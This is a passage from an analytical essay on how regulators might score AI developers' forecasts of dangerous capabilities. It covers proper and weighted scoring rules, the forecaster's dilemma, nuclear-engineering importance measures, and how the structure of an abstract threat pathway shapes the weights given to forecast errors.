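Many reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. Suppose the regulator used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. A forecaster who believed 5% and reported q would then have an expected penalty of 0.05 + 0.9q. They would minimize it by reporting zero, so the regulator would never hear about any danger that the forecaster thought less likely than not.

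### Multiplying the penalty for a miss

Now suppose the regulator decides that misses matter more and multiplies the Brier penalty by w whenever the event happens. The expected penalty becomes wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope as q changes is 2[(1 − p)q − wp(1 − q)], which is zero when

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With p = 5% and w = 10, the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.5/1.45, or about 34%. Exaggerating lowers the expected penalty by 28%, from 0.454 for the honest report of 5% to 0.328.

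| What the forecaster believes | Best report if w = 10 | Best report if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

The weight multiplies the forecaster's odds to give the best report. If the forecaster believes the probability is 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, the best report with w = 10 is odds of 10 to 19.

Replacing the Brier score with another proper score does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Under any proper score, the weighted expected penalty for a forecaster who believes p is proportional to the unweighted expected penalty for one who believes wp/(wp + 1 − p). Both therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting wp/(wp + 1 − p). *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) gives the general formula, which also covers forecasts of quantities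 such as rainfall. The best report is always the forecaster's true distribution with extra probability on the outcomes that carry extra weight.

The distortion can be large enough to change decisions. If the regulator sets w = 19 and the developer already acts at 5% under the cost-loss rule, they apply the same caution twice. A reported 5% then corresponds to a true belief of only 0.28%.

The regulator could try to correct for exaggeration by converting a reported 34% back to 5%, but this works only if every forecaster exaggerates by exactly the amount that maximizes their expected score. The same conversion would turn an honest report of 5% into about 0.5%, so the regulator would underestimate the danger most when the forecaster was honest.

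### The forecaster's dilemma

An extreme version of this weighting grades forecasts only in cases where a disaster happened. The formula then gives forecasters the best score for reporting 100% on any event with a probability above zero. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, observe that under such grading "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Skilled forecasters face a dilemma because their honest forecasts will look bad in the cases that attract public attention.

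Journalists often judge forecasters this way. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, they gave much of their attention to economists who had predicted it. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes that have a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows as much about each outcome as anyone can, while an "extremist" has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. But the extremist does better on the largest 5% of outcomes, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

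They found the same problem with real forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time predicted GDP growth best over the whole period, but a simpler baseline looked best when they counted only the quarters with the weakest growth. When they counted only the quarters with high inflation, all four of their models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

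The effect is weaker when events are easy to predict. In the simulation, the good forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases if its information is precise enough. Severe harm from AI models is hard to predict and rarely observed, so the effect is likely to be strong there. After an incident, an evaluator who had rated every model dangerous would seem to have been right.

A regulator can avoid rewarding exaggeration by grouping tests by forecast instead of by outcome. It can collect all the tests that a developer gave the model about a 20% chance of passing and check whether the model passed about one in five. It should include the tests the model failed, because the passes alone can't show whether a developer has good judgement or always gives high forecasts.

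### Weights on questions and thresholds

The regulator can weight questions differently without rewarding exaggeration if it sets each question's weight before anyone knows the answer. If it multiplies the whole Brier penalty by 5, whether or not the event happens, the expected penalty is five times as large for every report and is still lowest when the report is p. In the abstract pathway, it could give a weight of 5 to questions about step C and 1 to questions about step A, which would give the developer a reason to study C more carefully.

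The regulator also has to keep the weights fixed. If it gives tests more weight after seeing the model pass them, or bases the weights on how much harm each capability turns out to cause, the weights depend on the outcome again. Publishing them beforehand would let the developer and outsiders check that the weights have not changed.

A pass mark can also undo a proper score's incentive to report honestly. Suppose a developer passes a question if its Brier penalty is no more than 0.04. A developer that honestly reports 30% will fail, because its penalty will be either 0.09 or 0.49. If it reports 20% instead, it has a 70% chance of passing. The incentive to misreport is weaker when the regulator averages many questions, but making the consequences depend on the score itself is safer.

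Fixed weights also work when the forecast is about an amount. Suppose the regulator asks what share of the unseen tests a model will pass, and the developer gives the probability that the share will exceed 20%, 40% and 60%. The regulator grades each probability with the Brier score and counts the 60% question five times. If the developer believes there is a 10% chance of exceeding 60%, the expected penalty on that question is 0.45 for honestly reporting 10% and 0.65 for reporting 30%. The weight raises the penalty for exaggeration as well as for underestimation.

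If this sum uses a threshold at every possible value instead of three, it becomes the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proposed this score to emphasise a region of interest while remaining proper, unlike an earlier weighted test that forecasters could manipulate. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with weight only on thresholds in the top 5% of the range, the good forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better).

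The threshold-weighted score still counts false alarms, because a forecaster who gives the dangerous range a high probability scores worse when the outcome is harmless. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, compare it with a proper alternative that weights outcomes and adjusts the forecast to match. If only outcomes above a threshold have weight, the alternative measures how well a forecaster predicted the severity of the event, given that it happened, and ignores the probability the forecaster gave it. Someone who gave the event a 1% chance could score the same as someone who gave it 50%. They recommend the threshold-weighted score, or a close relative of it, for high-impact weather. That also seems right for capability thresholds, where whether the model reaches the threshold matters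 at least as much as how far it exceeds it.

### Choosing which decisions matter

Even an unweighted score makes some errors count for more than others. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that a general way of comparing forecasters includes all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. For a yes/no event, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write every proper score, apart from a few technical exceptions, as a mixture of simple penalties. Each of these belongs to one decision threshold t:

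- A false alarm, in which the forecast is above t but the event does not happen, costs t.
- A miss, in which the forecast is at or below t and the event happens, costs 1 − t.
- Any other result costs nothing.

This is the cost-loss rule with the loss set to 1. At a threshold of 5%, the penalty is 0.95 for a miss and 0.05 for a false alarm, a ratio of 19 to 1. A proper score is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds, with no negative weights. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes the converse, that any such weighted sum is proper. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing how much each possible decision matters.

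The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. Adding up 2t for all thresholds from 0 to q gives q², the score if the event does not happen, and adding up 2(1 − t) from q to 1 gives (1 − q)², the score if it does. The logarithmic score, which is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, has weights of 1/[t(1 − t)], so a 1% threshold gets about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold.

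The choice of scoring rule matters for rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, and another reports 51% when it is 60%. The second error's expected excess penalty is 100 times the first's under the Brier score, but the two are about equal under the logarithmic score, at 0.014 and 0.016. A developer that takes a precaution whenever the risk exceeds 0.5% would be misled only by the 0.1% forecast, so the supposedly neutral Brier score is a poor choice for that developer.

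Forecasters can sometimes be compared without choosing weights. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster has the lower penalty everywhere, it is better under every proper score. If the lines cross, which forecaster is better depends on the decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the total penalty for misses and false alarms at threshold t is 10(1 − t) + 100t for test X and 2(1 − t) + 200t for test Y. These are equal at a threshold of about 7.4%, so Y is better for developers with lower thresholds and X for those with higher ones.

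A regulator can also use the mixture to penalise misses more heavily than false alarms without encouraging exaggeration. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) gives a strictly proper score that does this. The penalty for reporting a probability q is q if the event does not happen and q − 1 − ln q if it does. Reporting 1% before an event that happens therefore incurs a penalty of 3.6, while reporting 99% before one that doesn't incurs 0.99. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% still has a lower expected penalty for reporting 5% (0.15) than for exaggerating to about 34% (0.35).

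Raising a forecast slightly reduces the penalty if the event happens and increases it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% does best by reporting 5% only if, at that report, the reduction is exactly 19 times the increase, because the event is 19 times less likely to happen than not. Multiplying the penalty by 10 when the event happens makes the reduction 190 times the increase, so forecasters raise their reports. Holzmann and Klar's score keeps the ratio at 19 and makes both changes larger at low probabilities, which in the mixture means giving more weight to low thresholds.

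The regulator can design such a score in many ways. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves that almost any penalty for events can be half of a proper score, as long as it never increases when the reported probability does. Once the regulator chooses that half, the honesty condition determines the penalty for non-events, apart from a constant. For forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2023) proposes a proper score that treats errors in the two directions differently.

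### Do weighted scores find the better forecaster?

A proper weighted score does not reward exaggeration, but it might not be good at identifying the better of two forecasters from limited data. Lerch and colleagues simulated many comparisons and counted how often a standard statistical test found the better forecast. They found little advantage in weighting, even when the weights emphasised the region where the forecasts differed. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why when one of the forecasts is exactly right. It shows that the most powerful test compares how probable the two forecasts made all the data. Comparing unweighted logarithmic scores does nearly the same thing, whereas weighting discards some of that information.

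They also found a more worrying problem with rare outcomes. When the weighted region contains few or no observations, the score favours whichever forecaster gave that region the lower probability. In one simulation, the worse forecast gave extreme values too little probability. As the weights moved further into the extremes, the tests stopped identifying the better forecast, and some increasingly favoured the worse one. A regulator that put all its weight on catastrophes, before any had happened, would give the best scores to the forecasters who thought catastrophes least likely.

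Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations mostly missed the purpose of weighting. Someone who cares only about one region should accept a forecast that is good there and bad elsewhere. They prove that the censored likelihood score is the best for this purpose of the weighted scores they consider. It uses the full forecast inside the region and only the total probability outside it. In one of their simulations, each of two forecasts was right on one side of the range and equally wrong on the other, and some weighted scores could distinguish them while unweighted scores could not.

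They found the same thing with real data when they compared two models of daily returns on Deutsche Bank shares over 1,525 days. The unweighted logarithmic score showed no significant difference between the models. The censored likelihood score showed that one model was significantly better at predicting losses of 1% or more, while the other seemed better on gains.

Both sides are right about the question they ask. Allen (2023) reasonably argues in *Weighted scoringRules* that weighted scores may be less powerful at distinguishing forecasts overall, but that any difference they find is easier to interpret. A more recent working paper, *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, supports Holzmann and Klar, reporting that tests have better power when they use censoring to compare forecasts in a region of interest. Regulators could choose the weights in advance and publish a threshold-weighted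 score alongside an unweighted one.

Neither kind of score can make up for a lack of data. Suppose the true probability on every question is 5%, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. By a standard approximation, an evaluator would need about 900 independent questions with the Brier score, or about 600 with the logarithmic score, to have an 80% chance of showing that the first forecaster is better. Prediction evaluations could reach those numbers with short automated tests, but hardly with human trials.

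### Chan's own remedies

Chan suggests that a regulator could grade the reasoning behind predictions as well as the predictions, so that an estimate with vague or faulty reasoning would count for less than the same estimate with good reasoning. This would help expose a developer that reports 34% when its evidence supports no more than 5%. It would also give the regulator something to judge when there are too few results for a reliable score. But grading reasoning requires expert judges, who may disagree or favour a well-written argument over a correct one. If misses still carry the extra penalty, the developer still has a reason to exaggerate and now has to write a convincing case for the higher figure.

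He also suggests penalising developers that consistently overestimate across several prediction evaluations. This works against large exaggerations. A developer that reports 34% on 20 independent tests is predicting about seven successes, but if the true probability is 5%, there will usually be no more than two. The penalty works much less well at low probabilities. If the developer reports 9% when the true probability is 1%, it is predicting about two successes in 20 tests, and seeing none would not be surprising even if 9% were right. A developer could also exaggerate by slightly less than the regulator can detect.

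A proper score is a better starting point than either remedy because it removes the incentive to exaggerate instead of relying on catching those who do. It can keep Chan's yes/no format. The regulator would ask whether the probability of success is above 5%, then penalize a "no" by 0.95 if the model succeeds and a "yes" by 0.05 if it fails. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) also relies on the fact that the penalty at one threshold depends only on which side of it the forecast falls. Answering "yes" would no longer be an exaggeration, because the developer would be saying only that success is more than 5% likely.

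The regulator would still have good reason to review the developer's reasoning. A developer gets the best average score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the probabilities it believes, but one that also wants its model approved may accept a worse score to make the model look safe. For dangers with a probability of 1% or less, it could understate the risk for a long time before the outcomes showed that its forecasts were too low.

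## How can a capability's part in causing harm be turned into a weight?

An evaluator can weight an error about a capability by how much the error changes the estimate of harm. This requires a risk model, a set of equations or a network that turns estimates for the steps of a threat pathway into expected harm. Nuclear engineers have made similar calculations for decades to decide which parts of a reactor need the most care.

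### Derivatives as weights

In the abstract pathway, steps A, B and C must all succeed, so the risk function is R = abc, where a, b and c are the chances of success at each step. With AI help these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and R is 0.108.

The partial derivative of R with respect to pᵢ, the chance of success at step i, is the rate at which R changes when pᵢ changes and the other chances stay the same. If the estimate of pᵢ is wrong by a small amount e, the estimate of R is wrong by about e × ∂R/∂pᵢ. When R is the product of the three chances, each derivative is the product of the other two.

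| | Derivative | Change in R from an error of 0.1 | Squared derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.0144 |
| Step B | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0324 |
| Step C | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.2916 |

An error of 0.1 about C therefore matters 4.5 times as much as the same error about A. C has the largest derivative because the actor usually gets through A and B, so a better chance at C nearly always helps.

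A regulator that grades forecasts with the Brier score would use the squared derivatives as weights, because the expected excess penalty under that score is the squared error in the probability. Multiplying that penalty by the squared derivative gives the squared error in R. Questions about C would then count about 20 times as much as questions about A. The regulator should calculate the weights from its own estimates. C's weight is (ab)², so if the regulator used the forecaster's estimates, the forecaster could reduce the penalty for errors about C by understating A or B.

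The weights also depend on the form of the risk model. If the actor gets three independent tries at C, the derivatives become 0.29, 0.44 and 1.04. Every error now matters more, but C's weight is about 3.5 times A's, down from 4.5 times. With three tries, the derivative also only approximates the effect of an error. Based on the derivative, raising C from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.104 to R, but the actual increase is 0.091. In the simple product, the derivative is exact for an error of any size, as long as only one step is wrong.

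Evaluators usually have a test score rather than a chance of success, so the weight must also include how much the chance of success changes per point. Suppose ten more points on a test of C correspond to an increase of 0.02 in the chance of success at C, while ten more points on a test of B correspond to an increase of 0.1 at B. A ten-point error on the test of C then changes R by 0.011, and a ten-point error on the test of B changes it by 0.018. R is still more sensitive to the chance of success at C, but the test of B deserves more weight per point because each point corresponds to a change in the chance of success that is five times as large.

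Within one pathway, the number of attempts and the harm from each success multiply every derivative by the same amount, so they don't affect the relative weights, but they do matter when comparing pathways. If another pathway has a tenth of the chance of success but causes a hundred times the harm, a step in it could easily deserve more weight than C. If one capability helps with steps in several pathways, the evaluator should add up its effects on expected harm across all of them.

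### Errors in points, percentages and odds

So far the errors have been in percentage points, and C has had the largest weight. If the errors are instead percentages of each estimate, all three steps have the same weight, because raising any one of a, b or c by 10% raises the product by 10%. An error of 0.1 is 11% of A's chance of success but 50% of C's, which is why C had a larger weight than A when the errors were in percentage points.

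A third option is to measure errors in terms of odds, as researchers often do in trials. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Error of equal size in | Relative weight of A | Relative weight of B | Relative weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Percentage of the estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Percentage of the odds (small errors) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

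These rows all give the same effect on harm for the same error. If C is really 0.3 and the evaluator enters 0.2, the estimate of R is too low by 0.054, whichever unit the evaluator uses for the error. The weight only converts a unit of error into a unit of harm, so "C has a weight of 4.5" means nothing until the evaluator states the unit.

The best unit for comparing steps depends on how the errors arise. If evaluators run similar trials for each step, the sampling errors will be roughly similar in percentage points, and C will deserve the most attention. Experts who guess at small probabilities are more likely to be wrong by a factor of two or ten. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for rare and severe events with little historical data. If an assessor puts any necessary step one band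 too low, the estimate for the whole pathway is also one band too low.

But an error that large isn't possible at every step. An evaluator who enters 0.9 for A cannot have underestimated it by more than a factor of 1.11, because no probability exceeds 1. The largest possible factor is 1.67 for B and 5 for C. So even when equal percentage errors matter equally, the evaluator could underestimate C by more than A or B.

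### Importance measures in nuclear engineering

Those factors of 1.11, 1.67 and 5 are values of risk achievement worth, one of several importance measures that nuclear engineers use to rank the parts of a system by their effect on risk. The engineers start from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could damage the reactor core. A component failure in that model corresponds to an actor's success at a step in a threat pathway, since both bring the harm closer.

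The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, defines the main measures in its glossary of risk terms. The values for the abstract pathway are:

| Measure | Definition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Change in risk per unit change in the event's probability | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | Share of the risk that would disappear if the event could not happen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
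| Risk reduction worth | Present risk divided by the risk if the event could not happen | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Risk achievement worth | Risk if the event were certain, divided by present risk | 1.11 | 1.67 | 5 |

Birnbaum importance is the derivative described earlier. Fussell-Vesely importance is 1 for every necessary step, because blocking any of them would stop the pathway, so it can't be used to rank A, B and C. It is useful for ranking when a step has an alternative. If the actor could replace B with another method that works half the time, independently of B, making B impossible would remove only 37.5% of the risk.

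The choice of measure depends on the purpose of the ranking. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) proposed risk reduction worth for finding the improvements that would reduce risk most, and risk achievement worth for finding the features whose reliability most needs protecting. An AI developer could use the first to choose which step to block, and the second to choose which step to watch for improvement in later models.

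*Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that an event's risk achievement worth can never exceed 1 divided by the event's probability. A necessary step always reaches this maximum. For such a step, risk achievement worth also equals the derivative divided by R, so in a simple chain like this one, risk achievement worth and the derivative give the same relative weights, 1 to 1.5 to 4.5.

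Risk achievement worth can rise when risk falls, so a developer that tracked only this number could mistake a successful safeguard for a growing danger. Vrbanić and colleagues give the example of a system whose single safety feature fails 10% of the time, which gives the feature a risk achievement worth of 10. Halving the feature's failure rate halves the risk but raises its risk achievement worth to 20, because the system now relies on a more reliable feature with no backup. Adding a backup that fails half the time reduces risk by the same amount but leaves the figure at 10. If a safeguard halved the chance of success at C, R would fall to 0.054 while C's risk achievement worth would double to 10.

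C's derivative would stay at 0.54, because it depends only on A and B, but the derivatives for A and B would halve. If C rose to 0.9 in a later model, B would become the bottleneck and have the largest derivative, 0.81, compared with 0.54 for A and C. Evaluators therefore need to recalculate the weights for each model.

### How nuclear regulators use the measures

In NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the regulator gave reactor operators the option of matching a component's requirements to its importance for safety. The draft *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* by NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, has cut-off values for doing so. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant category if it exceeds any one of these:

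- a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005, added up over all the ways the component can fail
- a risk achievement worth of 2 for any single failure
- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for the same reason.

The guideline gives the example of a valve that can fail in several ways. The highest risk achievement worth for any one of these failures is 1.7, which is under the limit. But the valve's Fussell-Vesely values add up to about 0.011, and the common-cause failure of this valve and two others has a risk achievement worth of 54. Both of these are over their limits, so the valve is a candidate on two of the three tests.

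Operators need more than one measure because rare and common failures can be important for different reasons. A component that fails once in 10,000 demands, but would multiply the plant's risk by 20 if it were certain to fail, has a Fussell-Vesely importance of only about 0.002, so the first test would miss it. A component that fails 5% of the time and has a risk achievement worth of 1.5 would fall below the limit of 2, even though it accounts for about 2.6% of the risk.

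NEI does not automatically class components below all the cut-offs as low-significance. It has analysts repeat the calculation with the probabilities of human error at their 95th percentile and then at their 5th, and do the same for common-cause failures. A panel of experts also reviews the results. AI evaluators could likewise recalculate their weights at the two percentiles. If B is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, its 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.42 and 0.78. C's derivative rises from 0.38 to 0.70 between them but is always the largest of the three, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact weights.

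NEI also warns about masking. If analysts have deliberately overestimated the risk from flooding, and flooding dominates the total, everything else looks unimportant. Under the guideline, analysts calculate the measures both with and without the dominant contributor. Safety margins in AI evaluations could have the same effect. Suppose a second, unrelated pathway has an expected harm of 0.05, in the same units as the first pathway's 0.108. C then has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 68%. If cautious evaluators enter 0.5 for the second pathway, C's importance falls to 18%, even though the evidence about C hasn't changed. It would be better to calculate weights from central estimates and add the margin afterwards.

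The cut-offs don't carry over to AI. All three steps in the example have a Fussell-Vesely importance 200 times the nuclear limit because the example has only three steps, while a reactor model has a great many components. Even for reactors, the cut-offs are partly a convention. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that some applications counted a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2, or if the first was above 0.1 or the second above 100. Other applications used other values, and the committee said the relation between these choices and the actual risk of an accident was unknown.

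The committee's more basic objection also seems right for AI. It preferred to compare decisions by their direct effect on risk, and to use importance measures when that effect is hard to calculate. A group of components can also matter when none of them matters alone, and an incomplete risk model distorts every measure derived from it.

US regulators now propose to rely on direct calculation for one such decision. According to ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a change to a plant would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly frequency of core damage, and the plant's total would have to stay below 10⁻⁴. An AI developer with a usable risk model could also calculate directly. If it has promised safeguards once a pathway's probability reaches 0.1 and its estimate is 0.108, the requirement would disappear if the chance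 of success at a single step fell by about 0.015 at C, 0.044 at B or 0.067 at A. The developer may find these figures more useful than any weight.

Nuclear regulators use importance measures to decide how much care a component needs, so using them to weight forecast errors extends their purpose. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that neural networks, unlike power equipment, do not divide into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. An evaluator can still list the steps of a threat pathway without dividing the model into parts, because the steps belong to the actor's task. But if a model can find a way around a step, R omits a route, and the derivatives will overstate that step's importance.

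### Past uplift and present sensitivity

A capability's causal contribution to harm could mean how much of the uplift so far it produced, or how much an error about it would now distort the estimate. In the example, B produced most of the uplift, but an error about C would distort the estimate most.

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, B accounts for 73% of the pathway's 4.5-fold uplift, C for 19% and A for 8%. Another way to see B's role is to take the AI help away from one step at a time. The pathway's chance of success falls from 0.108 to 0.036 without help at B, to 0.081 without help at C, and to 0.096 without help at A. These reductions add up to 0.111, which is more than the total uplift of 0.084, because help with one step is worth more to an actor who also has help with the others. (Shapley values are one way of dividing up the overlap.)

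The reduction for each step is its derivative multiplied by how much AI help raised its chance of success. For B, this is 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072. C's derivative is three times as large, but AI help raised C's chance of success by only 0.05, so its reduction is 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.027. Sensitivity is the derivative alone, so it does not depend on how much AI help has raised a step's chance of success.

Using either measure for the other's purpose leads to bad decisions. A regulator that weighted forecast errors by past contribution would count errors about B nearly four times as heavily as errors about C, although a ten-point error about C changes the estimate three times as much as the same error about B. A developer that used derivatives to decide where to withhold the model's help would concentrate on C. Withholding all help with C would remove less than a third of the uplift, compared with six-sevenths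 for B.

A capability's past contribution to uplift is also a poor guide to how much it will matter in the next model. C has contributed much less than B so far, but if the next model tripled C from 0.2 to 0.6, the pathway's probability of success would rise from 0.108 to 0.324. Raising B to 1 would increase it only to 0.18.

### The choice of baseline

Uplift is a comparison, so the weights depend on what the evaluator compares the model with. They also depend on whether the evaluator calculates them from the chances of success with or without AI help. Without AI help, the derivatives for A, B and C are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.16. B's derivative is then close to C's because both were hard for an unaided actor. Weights for errors about the model now in use should come from the with-AI column.

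Errors in the baseline estimates have the opposite effect, so an evaluator who overestimates what people can do unaided will underestimate the uplift. How much this matters depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the true chance of unaided success at C is 0.05 rather than 0.15, the uplift rises from 0.084 to 0.100 as a difference, but from 4.5 to 13.5 as a ratio. An evaluator who reports ratios therefore has to study unaided actors at least as carefully as aided ones.

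*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends the ratio as the main measure because it is easy to interpret and has no units, so researchers can compare it across tasks. The baseline is a person with ordinary tools such as web search. Studies should also test the AI system alone, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether the person and the model produced the result together or the person only passed on the model's answer. The paper also notes that reports on red teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful output from a model) rarely include a baseline.

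When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite. The paper treats this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. That is a reasonable warning, but the ratio can't serve as a weight, because it is infinite whether the model raises the chance of success to one in a million or to nine in ten. A small study can also produce an infinite ratio by chance. If none of 20 unaided people succeed and 12 of 20 succeed with AI, the measured ratio is infinite, but the true unaided rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), which would make the ratio about 4.

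Ratios for single steps can also mislead because improvements multiply across the necessary steps of a pathway. The paper gives a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a study should be able to detect. No step in the abstract pathway comes near 5, yet the whole pathway reaches 4.5. If three necessary steps each improved by a factor of 4, each would fall below 5, but the pathway would be 64 times as likely to succeed. The minimum effect for a single step should therefore be smaller than the minimum for the whole pathway.

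Evaluators also have to decide whether the baseline includes AI models that people already have. Suppose an older, freely available model already raises B to 0.5 but does nothing for A or C. The pathway then succeeds with probability 0.06 without the new model, so the new model adds 0.048 instead of 0.084. This change in baseline also reduces B's share of the new model's uplift from 73% to 31% on the logarithmic scale, and C now has the largest share, at 49%.

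The decision about releasing that model should be based on the comparison with existing tools, because withholding the model would not remove the help people can already get. But a regulator that always used the latest models as its baseline could approve many small increases without noticing the total. It should also keep a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, and publish the absolute chances of success so that others can make their own comparisons.

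### Sensitivity and uncertainty

A large derivative means an error would matter, but not that an error is likely. If evaluators already know C almost exactly, any error in it will be small and have little effect, despite its weight of 0.54. The NRC's glossary includes a measure that accounts for both, called uncertainty importance, which is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the standard deviation of the estimate. The standard deviation describes how far the truth is likely to be from the central estimate.

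Suppose evaluators have run large trials of A and C but only a small one of B, and that they consider every value in each of the following ranges equally likely.

| | Range | Standard deviation | Derivative | Uncertainty importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.029 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Step B | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.18 | 0.021 |
| Step C | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.016 |

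B now ranks first, although the pathway estimate is three times as sensitive to C. If the three uncertainties are independent, B accounts for about 63% of the variance in the estimate, C for 35% and A for 2%. If C's range were instead 0.05 to 0.35, C's uncertainty importance would be 0.047, more than twice B's.

Evaluators should use the combined figure before they know the errors, for example when deciding which estimate to worry about. When a regulator later grades a forecast against the result, the penalty already includes the size of the error, so the weight should be the derivative (or its square) alone. Multiplying by the standard deviation as well would count uncertainty twice, and would penalize large errors too lightly where evaluators had been confident in their estimates.

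The standard deviation also has to cover errors other than sampling noise. Suppose the trial of C gave the range in the table, but under-elicitation typically makes such estimates too low by 0.1. The typical error, combining the bias with the noise, is then about 0.104 instead of 0.029, and C's uncertainty importance rises from 0.016 to 0.056. An evaluator who used only the trial's margin of error would rank B first, even though C has the higher uncertainty importance.

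## What happens to the weights when capabilities depend on one another?

In most threat pathways, a capability's effect on harm depends on other capabilities, so its weight is not fixed. In the abstract pathway, C has the largest weight because actors usually get through A and B, so changing the estimate for A or B also changes the weight of C. The size of the change depends on how the capabilities combine. Errors about several capabilities at once can also matter more or less than their separate weights imply.

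### Four ways to combine capabilities

A risk model can combine the same three chances of success, 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, in at least four ways. The weights in the table are derivatives, as before.

| Structure | Formula | Result | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is necessary | abc | 0.108 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Any one is enough | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) | 0.968 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
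| Strict bottleneck | The smallest of a, b and c | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive index | (a + b + c)/3 | 0.567 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When all three capabilities are necessary, the weakest one, C, has the largest weight. When any one of them is enough, the order reverses, because C matters only if A and B both fail, which happens 4% of the time. An evaluator who knew all three probabilities exactly but was wrong about whether harm requires all three capabilities or only one would study the wrong capability.

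Real pathways mix these structures. Suppose the actor has a second, independent route to the same harm that works 30% of the time. The chance of success then rises from 0.108 to 1 − (1 − 0.108)(1 − 0.3), or 0.376. C's derivative falls from 0.54 to 0.378, because a better chance at C makes no difference when the second route works. The weights of A and B also fall by 30%. An evaluator who overlooked the second route would give C 43% too much weight and report less than a third of the true risk.

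The two routes may also share a step. If both require A, and the rest of the second route works a third of the time, the total is almost the same, at 0.372. But A's derivative rises to 0.41, which is nearly five times its value when the routes were separate and larger than C's (0.36).

A strict bottleneck fits cases where the weakest capability limits the result, however strong the others are. The three steps would also behave this way if everyone who could do C could do B, and everyone who could do B could do A. C has all the weight until it passes B at 0.6, after which B has all of it. If a new model raised C from 0.2 to 0.7, the result would rise by only 0.4, because the last 0.1 adds nothing. Evaluators can ignore A and B only if they are sure that C is the lowest. If C is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, there is a 37.5% chance that B is the bottleneck, so B's average weight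 is 0.375.

The additive index is the only one of the four with constant weights, which makes it convenient, but it lets strength in one capability make up for the absence of another. If an actor were certain to succeed at A and B but to fail at C, the index would be 0.67, higher than in the example, even though the pathway could never succeed.

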